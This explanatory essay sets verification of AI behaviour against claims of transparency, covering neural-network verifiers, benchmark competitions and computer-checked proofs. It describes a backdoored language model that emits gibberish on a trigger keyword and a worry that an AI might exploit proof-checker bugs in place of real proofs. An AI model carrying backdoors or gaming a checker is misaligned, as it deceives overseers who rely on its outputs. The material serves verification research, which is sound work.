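# Verifying what an AI system does, compared with claiming that it is transparent

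## What a claim about an AI system's behaviour says, and what would verify it

Verifying an AI system means gathering evidence about what it does that could have shown a stated claim to be false but did not. This evidence can come from a mathematical proof, a test on cases new to the system, or a replication of a result by people who had no part in producing it. Developers and regulators also vouch for AI systems by calling them transparent, for example because the equations are short enough to read or because researchers have explained what goes on inside. People cite both verification and transparency as reasons to trust a system, and can easily confuse the two.

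Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text encoded as numbers, into an output. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed multipliers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (commonly, replacing negative results with zero) and passes the results on. *Understanding understanding* (2020) writes the network as y = N(x, W), where x is the input, W is the weights and y is the output. A network that plays a simple video game may have twenty thousand weights, and a large language model has billions.

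Developers usually set a neural network's weights by training rather than by hand. They pick a measure of error, called the loss, and a program adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss on a collection of examples. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. Its developers write the training program rather than the answers, so they too have to find out what the model does.

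### The four parts of a behavioural claim

A behavioural claim specifies a system, a range of inputs or conditions, a property, and a strength. The system includes the model version, the standing instructions that an operator puts before the user's question, and any filter on the replies. The strength is "always", "at most at rate p", or "on these cases".

Suppose a company advertises that its model "is safe for medical questions". No observation could refute that claim, because it doesn't specify which questions count or what "safe" means. In each of the three replacements below, the system f is version 3 of the company's assistant with its standard instructions, and the property P is that a reply recommends no drug dose above the maximum in the national formulary.

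1. For every question x of up to 500 words, P holds for the reply f(x).
2. When x is a random question from those that adult patients send to a named clinic, the probability that P fails is at most 1 in 1,000.
3. P held for the replies to 500 questions that pharmacists wrote in March, each asked once.

The claim about every question needs a proof, because there are far too many possible questions to test, though a single excessive dose would refute it. The claim about a rate needs a random sample. If the true rate of bad replies were exactly 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain none with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so 3,000 clean replies are decent evidence that the rate is lower. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean replies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the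 usual requirement for critical computer-controlled systems at less than one failure in a billion demands, which is far too low to verify by sampling alone. The claim about 500 questions is the easiest to check, but extending it to any other question requires a further argument.

Claims this precise are uncommon. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) judges that claims about AI development are often too vague for outsiders to assess from what developers publish. The report, written by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, calls for verifiable claims, defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely the statements are to be true. This definition is deliberately looser than formal verification, which aims for mathematical certainty under stated assumptions. It also covers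 more than claims about a system's behaviour, since the report's examples include developers' promises about their own conduct, such as not selling systems intended to cause harm.

Brundage and colleagues borrow a scheme from safety engineering with three elements: a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. People tend to skip the argument. For example, five hundred clean replies to pharmacists' questions are evidence that "the assistant rarely recommends an overdose", but somebody still has to argue that those questions resemble the ones patients ask. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an approach in measurement theory that treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a test score, so the person drawing the inference has to spell it out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly asks researchers to state the intended interpretation, the population,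 the test protocol and the decision that the score will inform.

### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

All three claims about the assistant could be true and the assistant could still be dangerous. It might tell a man with chest pain to wait until Monday to seek care. It might also satisfy the property by refusing every question, which would help nobody. The fault would then be in the specification, the precise statement of what the system is supposed to do.

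Engineers call the two checks verification and validation. In NASA's guidance, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the distinction its best-known form in 1984, as two questions that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

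The word "validation" causes confusion in AI because machine-learning developers often use it for a step in tuning a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers of AI-enabled medical devices not to use the word that way in their submissions, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA uses "validation" to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. It also recommends that validation data represent the patients on whom doctors will use the device, MedTech Dive reported.

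A test can fail as validation even when its scores are calculated correctly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format, such as the same type of score or task, agreed more closely with each other than with benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept. A high score on a test of bias may therefore partly reflect skill at that kind of test. A proof cannot provide validation either, because it starts from the specification and cannot show that the specification captures what people need.

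Different kinds of claim need different verifiers. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three classes. Formal verifiers, such as proof assistants, type checkers and the rules of a game, give a decisive answer within a specified formal system. Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials, replication studies and crash statistics, give a probable answer based on observation. The paper puts software test suites in this class because even a thorough suite is incomplete. Social-normative verifiers are institutions that check decisions about people's rights and opportunities, for instance in credit, hiring or criminal justice. The assistant's claim about every question needs a formal verifier, and the claim about a rate needs an empirical one. Whether the formulary's maximum dose is an acceptable stand-in for "safe" is a medical judgement, so it falls mostly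 to institutions.

### Four things that people call transparency

A developer who calls a system transparent may mean that its weights are open, so anybody can download and run the network, or that the model is short enough to read, like a small decision tree or a brief equation. Researchers who study neural networks more often mean that they can explain which parts of the network compute what. In policy, the word usually means disclosure. Brundage and colleagues define transparency as making information about a developer's operations or systems available to people inside and outside the organisation.

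Definitions of transparency often combine these senses. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who defines transparency as the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce" the mechanisms by which AI systems decide and learn, and extends it to the governance of data. Her definition covers at least three of the four senses. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, separates transparency from verification more clearly, with a section on verification and validation in one chapter and a separate chapter on transparency and labelling.

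Transparency in each sense can help someone verify a claim. Open weights let outsiders run their own tests, and disclosure lets them learn what the developer tested and how. But a company could publish the weights of an assistant that recommends lethal doses, along with a frank account of how it was trained, and every claim about its transparency would be true.

### An exact function that nobody can foresee

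Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour on all possible inputs. But reading the weights does not tell anyone what the network will do. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that after training, researchers have a complete description of the network and its computations, but neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how the processing works.

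In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could identify what a small network was for from its raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in London and got the same result on the original games. They then trained networks on games of their own. Given about seventeen thousand numbers and no tools, Astra recovered the layout of a Whac-A-Mole game, including its nine holes, and named the game in all three runs. But it wrongly concluded that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it and avoids the action that actually whacks the mole. Goworek and colleagues call weight reading a useful first look but "not yet a way to tell what a trained model will do".

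Other results from the same weeks are similar. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers. The model did local arithmetic well. For example, it correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps in one set of networks. But it mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) summarises work by Liu and Yang, who found that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

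Astra can also write a network's weights directly, and one network it wrote this way, which plays the game Breakout, is an exception. When Goworek and colleagues asked two models to translate it back into ordinary code, both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network was in effect an ordinary program, with a few large weights acting as switches. So the obstacle is what training does to weights, not the fact that they are numbers.

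Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar limit with a more generous set-up that let Astra write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 448 problems whose answers depended on the supplied weights alone, but 514 of the 742 whose answers depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen. Better models will probably narrow that gap, and Astra's successor already did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks. But part of the gap seems permanent, because some claims depend on facts that can't be learned from the weights. For example, whether at most 1 reply in 1,000 recommends an overdose depends on which questions patients send.

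### Does deployment require transparency?

Konrad and colleagues accept that knowing how a system produces its outputs is relevant to whether people should use it, which they call the open-box principle. The fallacy in their title is the stronger demand that this knowledge be the deciding condition for deployment. They argue that transparency is not necessary where someone can check the outputs independently. Societies license surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw the licence.

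Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a system's mechanism is not sufficient either. A system whose mechanism everyone understands may still lack a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring after release, an accountable party, a route of appeal, or a procedure for withdrawing it. They would mark each of these six as present or absent and judge the system by its lowest mark, so that strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. Their clearest case is medicine, where the FDA has authorised hundreds of AI devices whose mechanisms remain only partly understood. One review found that the documents for just 62 of 692 devices included a prospective study of performance after release, and explaining the devices' internals would not supply the missing studies.

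In one clinical setting, the share of hazards detectable in a model's internal activity was 53 percentage points higher than the share reflected in its answers. This result has been cited as evidence that understanding a model does not bring control over it. It also matters for prediction, because an inspector who saw only the internal activity would have expected much better answers than patients got.

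The argument against sufficiency seems right. The surgeon example is weaker support for the argument against necessity, because examiners have long experience of how people who pass an examination behave outside it. Konrad and colleagues stress that AI capability is uneven between neighbouring tasks. They cite an experiment in which consultants with AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond the system's ability. This unevenness makes a pass on one set of cases a poorer guide to the next. *AI, Trust, and Teaming (2026)* holds that "trust does not demand transparency", and asks the reader to imagine an opaque military system that always works as intended across myriad test conditions. The difficulty is knowing how such a system will behave in conditions nobody tested.

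The best reply to the whole position is that tests sample behaviour, and the internals may reveal what the samples miss. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden rule that a model follows only when a certain trigger appears in its input. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular keyword. A million test questions without the keyword would show nothing wrong. They then gave Astra the weights of this model and of a clean one, told it that one of the two had a backdoor, and let it read but not run anything. It picked the right model in all 10 runs. When they added the backdoor only after normal training, it was right in 7 of 10, which is not clearly better than guessing. It never found the keyword or described what the model would do. The internals therefore revealed something that ordinary tests would have missed, but Astra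 had a clean model for comparison and a warning in advance, and an inspector can't normally count on either.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point from an engineering perspective. They argue that testing for very low failure rates must be supported by a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and conclude that designers should trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler safeguards. Konrad and colleagues concede part of this. They write that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect any deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal.

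The two sides are then closer than the word "fallacy" suggests, and they differ mostly over the strength of the claim at stake. A good random sample is enough to verify a moderate failure rate on a known and stable population of questions, and nobody has to understand the network. Sampling is not enough to verify a rate of one failure in a billion, or to verify behaviour on inputs that an attacker chooses. No sample of practical size can verify a claim about every input. That requires a proof, in which a computer works through the weights themselves and no person needs to understand them.

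## Proving properties of a neural network

Neural-network verifiers are programs that prove or refute claims about every input in a stated set. The user supplies a network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier searches for a permitted input that leads to a forbidden output. If it finds one, the answer is "counterexample", and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it shows that no such input exists, the answer is "proven". If time or memory runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

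For an image classifier and a small photograph of a stop sign, the permitted inputs might be all images that differ from the photograph by at most one brightness step in each pixel value, and the forbidden outputs might be those in which another class scores higher than "stop sign". A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, each with three options, so there are more than 10^1,465 permitted inputs, too many to test.

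A verifier is sound if it never returns "proven" for a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proven" or a counterexample. Soundness matters more, because a user who gets "unknown" at least knows that the claim is still open.

### From a loose bound to a proof

A network with two inputs is enough to show how verifiers work. The inputs x1 and x2 can take any value from −1 to 1, and the network computes

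a = x1 + x2, b = x1 − x2, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. The claim is that y never exceeds 2.5. In a few trials, y is 2 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), which suggests that the claim is true but doesn't prove it for the points in between.

The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity in turn. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the method returns "unknown". The bound is loose because the method does not account for a and b both depending on x2. They can't both reach 2 at once, since a does so only when x2 is 1 and b only when x2 is −1.

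This looseness can compound over many steps. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which a system updates a pair of numbers at every step, much as some networks do when they read a text word by word. Each update rotates the pair by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a small input of size at most ε. The true values stay within about 4.7ε of zero. But a rotated square needs a larger upright box to contain it, so the interval bounds grow by at least a fifth at each step. After 50 steps, they allow values of about 22,700ε.

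Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. Suppose a unit's input z can be anything from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of ReLU then lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For a and b, which both range from −2 to 2, this gives ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1 and ReLU(b) ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding the two gives y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2, which is x1 + 2, because x2 cancels. The bound is therefore 3, which is better than 4 but still too high, because the straight line overestimates ReLU in the middle of the range. At z = 0, for example, the line is at 1 and ReLU is at 0. A unit whose input cannot change sign, which researchers call stable, is already linear and adds no error of this kind.

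Some verifiers use a shape called a zonotope instead. They write every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1, and add a new noise term for every unstable unit. In the example, this also gives an upper bound of 3, but the lower bound is −1, which is worse than the 0 from plain intervals. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same small network with inputs between 0 and 1 and reports an upper bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) treats intervals and zonotopes as forms of abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs with simplified sets of values. It warns that such techniques "can make stupid mistakes" when the sets are much too large, though they work well in practice.

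Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. When a ≤ 0, ReLU(a) is zero, and the bound on y falls to 2. When a ≥ 0, ReLU(a) equals a, but the bound on y is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again on the sign of b.

| Case | Value of y | Inequalities that give the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | ReLU(b), at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | half of x1 ≤ 1, half of −x2 ≤ 1 | 2 |
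| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2·x1 | twice x1 ≤ 1 | 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | a = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 2 |

The cases cover every input, and y is at most 2 in each, so the claim is proven. The bound is also exact, since y equals 2 at (1, 0). If the claim had been that y never exceeds 1.9, that point would have been a counterexample.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because only linear expressions remain once a verifier has split on every unstable unit. But a network with 300 unstable units has up to 2^300 sign patterns to check, or about 10^90. Branch and bound is therefore practical only when good bounds settle most branches early, as happened above for a ≤ 0.

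### Hard in the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the counterexample. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so a fast method for solving it could be used to solve them all quickly.

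3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "p or not-q or r". In the translation to a network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Each clause becomes a unit, which for the example above computes ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r). This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each variable also gets two units that compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1. The property to verify is that these quantities are never all zero. The counterexamples to it are exactly the choices that satisfy the formula.

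So unless P equals NP, which most theorists doubt, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. NP-completeness alone does not establish how slow the worst cases must be, so stronger bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The translation above adds only one unit per clause and two per variable, so the hypothesis implied a similar bound for verifying networks. In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Bounds that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. The 2017 theorem does not depend on it and still holds, and whether P equals NP remains open.

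The refutation does not automatically make verifiers faster either. To use a faster 3-SAT algorithm, someone would have to translate the network and all its arithmetic into a formula, which could be so much larger than the network that the speedup disappears.

Worst-case hardness poorly predicts how hard a particular network is to verify. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. The original attempts to verify ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. Four tools also solved all 100 networks that Edoardo Manino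 built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

How hard a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. The textbook describes theoretical results showing that any network can be approximated closely by another for which interval bounds work well, but the known construction is probably exponentially large. In practice, developers who want proofs train the network from the start to have tight bounds.

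### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The annual competition between verification tools is the best evidence of what they can do. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. In each test, a tool tries to prove or disprove one claim about one network within a time limit. It gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown", and it loses 150 for an incorrect result.

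*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools for 16 main benchmarks. In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 instances. The table gives results for the four leading tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
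|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines the methods of the worked example at large scale on a graphics processor: it computes linear bounds, tunes them by small steps, and feeds the conditions from each split back into the bounds. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging the input in the most harmful direction, then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It found most of the counterexamples that the winner found but barely a quarter as many proofs. Most of the extra work therefore goes into proving the claims that are true.

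An AI model wrote vibecheck, the tool that came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck solved 92% of the instances, and the winner, which draws on years of research by several universities, solved 94%. All the other tools solved far fewer.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about this network, which covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. This is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because if the permitted changes are small enough, most units cannot change sign and the network behaves almost linearly over the whole set of permitted inputs.

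Proofs about larger changes are harder even for much smaller networks. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make proofs easier and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 claims about them. It ran out of time on about 5% of the claims, and on 14% for one network. The training also lowers accuracy. One of the networks, trained to withstand changes of 8/255 in each pixel value, classified only 57% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for 35% of the images.

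Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard tools must hold the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single processor. They adapt techniques for spreading the training of large models over many processors. More memory would let tools verify larger networks, but it would not reduce the number of cases to split.

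### Verifiers also need checking

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result, though the count mixes different kinds of error. Agate, a new tool by a single developer, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blames on a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. Such errors are easy to catch because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample. A false "proven" is more dangerous because it comes with no input to test.

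SobolBox, another entrant, shows why soundness matters. It tests a network thoroughly, by sampling many inputs and searching around the most extreme results, and may return "proven" if this testing finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox solved every instance on two benchmarks, but on a third, with networks that generate images, it gave 2 incorrect results in 21 instances.

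When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the counterexample if it is valid and otherwise side with the proof, so a false proof earns full points unless somebody finds a counterexample. In 2026, a tool called ACT returned "proven" for all 200 instances in a benchmark of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. ACT came tenth overall and had ten incorrect results elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. Either ACT has a much better method for transformers or some of its proofs are wrong, and the scores don't show which. Similarly, vibecheck's clean record means only that nobody caught an error.

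Some benchmarks include problems with known answers. Manino's 3-SAT networks come from formulas whose answers he knows, and SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result was on SoundnessBench.

Rounding is another problem. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the same sum can give slightly different results on different machines or when its terms are added in a different order. Most verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic and not to a deployed copy with ordinary 32-bit rounding. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding, but only when it runs on a conventional processor.

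Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to exceed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove the original claim while another refuted a slightly relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of standard software. If the output counted as forbidden only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool kept its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise because results in borderline cases can still depend on the details of the software.

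The better remedy is a proof certificate, a record that lets a separate and much simpler program check the verifier's conclusion. The table of cases in the worked example is a small certificate. The checker must confirm that the cases cover every combination of signs, that each expression for y follows from the network, and that the listed inequalities add up to the bound. For instance, doubling both sides of x1 ≤ 1 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, which rules out any y above 2.5 in that case. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found its multipliers. The checker can also use exact fractions, so rounding inside the verifier no longer matters, although rounding in the deployed network still does.

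Certificates can be very long, because a hard proof may have millions of cases. A counterexample is always short, but nobody knows how to make every proof short, and doing so would show that NP equals coNP, which most theorists think unlikely. Ladner and colleagues cite several recent papers on generating certificates, and they list requiring certificates from every tool as a longer-term goal. Until then, a user who is told that a property is "proven" is trusting the verifier's code.

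### Language models

The transformers for which ACT returned 200 proofs classified small images and had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because attention, one of their main steps, multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and the verifier must also bound these products. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable linear bounds for them in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

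Text also makes the input set harder to define, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel can. It can only be replaced by another word. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable synonyms, there are 5^20 versions of the sentence, or about 10^14. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) avoids listing them. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the paper uses the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all the word's synonyms. A proof for this region covers every version of the sentence. But the region also contains points that correspond to no word, so a proof can fail because of an input that nobody could type.

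One of the most advanced results for a whole language model concerns GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small numerical changes to the model's input can alter its prediction of the next word or piece of a word. At the largest size of change, 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It had certified 54% with a lower safety multiplier of 1.5, but when the researchers attacked the model directly with smaller changes, the prediction flipped in two certified cases. They then raised the multiplier to 2, and no further attack succeeded. Because the researchers set this safety margin in response to attacks, the certificates are better evidence than a test alone but weaker than a proof.

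Ladner and Althoff found that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they analysed models layer by layer to check whether simplified stand-ins match the original computations. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. In those cases the claim that the prediction is stable is false, so even a better verifier could not prove it. Work on larger models has begun, for instance in *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper on GPT models by the team behind NeuralSAT.

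Proofs are more practical for small filters placed around a language model. One competition benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Some detect when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and others handle medical queries where a chatbot's advice could do harm. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer for every set of numbers in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The two best tools settled all 1,080 claims, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to real sentences. The proofs cover only the classifier, and they don't apply to paraphrases whose numbers fall outside the box.

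We are far from being able to prove that a medical assistant will never recommend an overdose in reply to any question of up to 500 words. Current models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2, and they write replies of hundreds of words rather than one. Even with better verifiers, someone would still have to define "recommends an overdose" as a mathematical property of text.

### Stability near known inputs

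Most claims in the competition's image benchmarks are about local robustness, meaning that the network's answer should not change when a given input changes slightly. This is useful, especially where an attacker might tamper with the input, but it does not make the answer correct. A network that answers "benign" for every scan is perfectly stable, yet it misses every malignant tumour. Benchmarks usually avoid this problem by requiring the correct label, which a person has to supply for each image. That works only for images already labelled, and a new photograph will differ from all of them by far more than one brightness step per pixel.

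*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. It cites the size of modern networks, the lack of formal specifications for many desired properties, and how easily people find failures. It recommends statistical guarantees instead, based on how often the system meets each kind of input in use. Verifiers have improved since 2023, but many desired properties still lack formal specifications.

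Athavale and colleagues try to extend robustness from selected inputs to all of them. No useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because two nearly identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of the boundary between classes. Their definition therefore requires two nearby inputs to receive the same class only when the network is highly confident about both. Earlier work required this whenever the network was confident about at least one of them, a condition that even sensible networks often failed.

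The verifier now has to compare every pair of nearby inputs instead of examining one neighbourhood at a time, which is much harder. Earlier tools could handle about 15 ReLU units, and the new one can handle 500, or six layers of 50. Networks of this size have real uses, such as classifying particles at CERN and recognising human activities from wearable sensors. But the guarantee is still about consistency, so a network that is confidently wrong about a whole region of inputs would pass.

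The strongest claims concern small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can specify which advisories are unacceptable in each situation, and a proof covers every situation in the stated range. Another competition benchmark, cersyve, concerns control tasks with two to six variables. Tools must determine whether a safety condition holds in every state within given limits, and whether a system that starts in a safe state stays in one. The two best tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. These proofs assume the equations of motion are correct, so they apply to the real machine only as far as those equations describe it.

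## Checking each output, and proving a whole system safe

Verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, but people can often get a guarantee about what a model produces without proving anything about the model. One way is to check each output before relying on it. If an opaque program outputs a proposed solution to a 3-SAT formula, anyone can substitute the values and see whether every clause holds. Another way is to prove that the system around the AI will block every unsafe action.

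### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematics in a formal language. In Lean, one of the best known, the user writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a component called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. For example, the kernel may accept Q based on a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, after checking that P is the same statement in both. Everything that helps to find the proof, including any AI, is outside the kernel. If it produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it, so the user has to trust only the kernel, which is comparatively small.

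The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at the negative even integers. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

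Computers had checked it by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described it long before the proof appeared, so nobody could have bent the statement to fit the proof.
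2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export, which is a plain record that cannot run hidden code.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because a Lean file can add its own, and the kernel would accept a proof that assumed its conclusion as an axiom.

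These checks verified the theorem, but not any claim about how Claude behaves. Claude could still fail at the next problem or give a wrong drug dose, and neither error would cast doubt on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why this difference matters. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error.

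The checks also did not require anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein began a human-readable guide, but the draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A shorter Lean version, of 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. People may eventually read and understand the shorter version, but the theorem was already certain.

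### Who checks the checker?

The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that very few serious ones turned up for many years, until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody had asked it to.

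The remedy was a checker that is itself proved correct. Claude wrote one, con-leche, and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but the compiler could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore had AI translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

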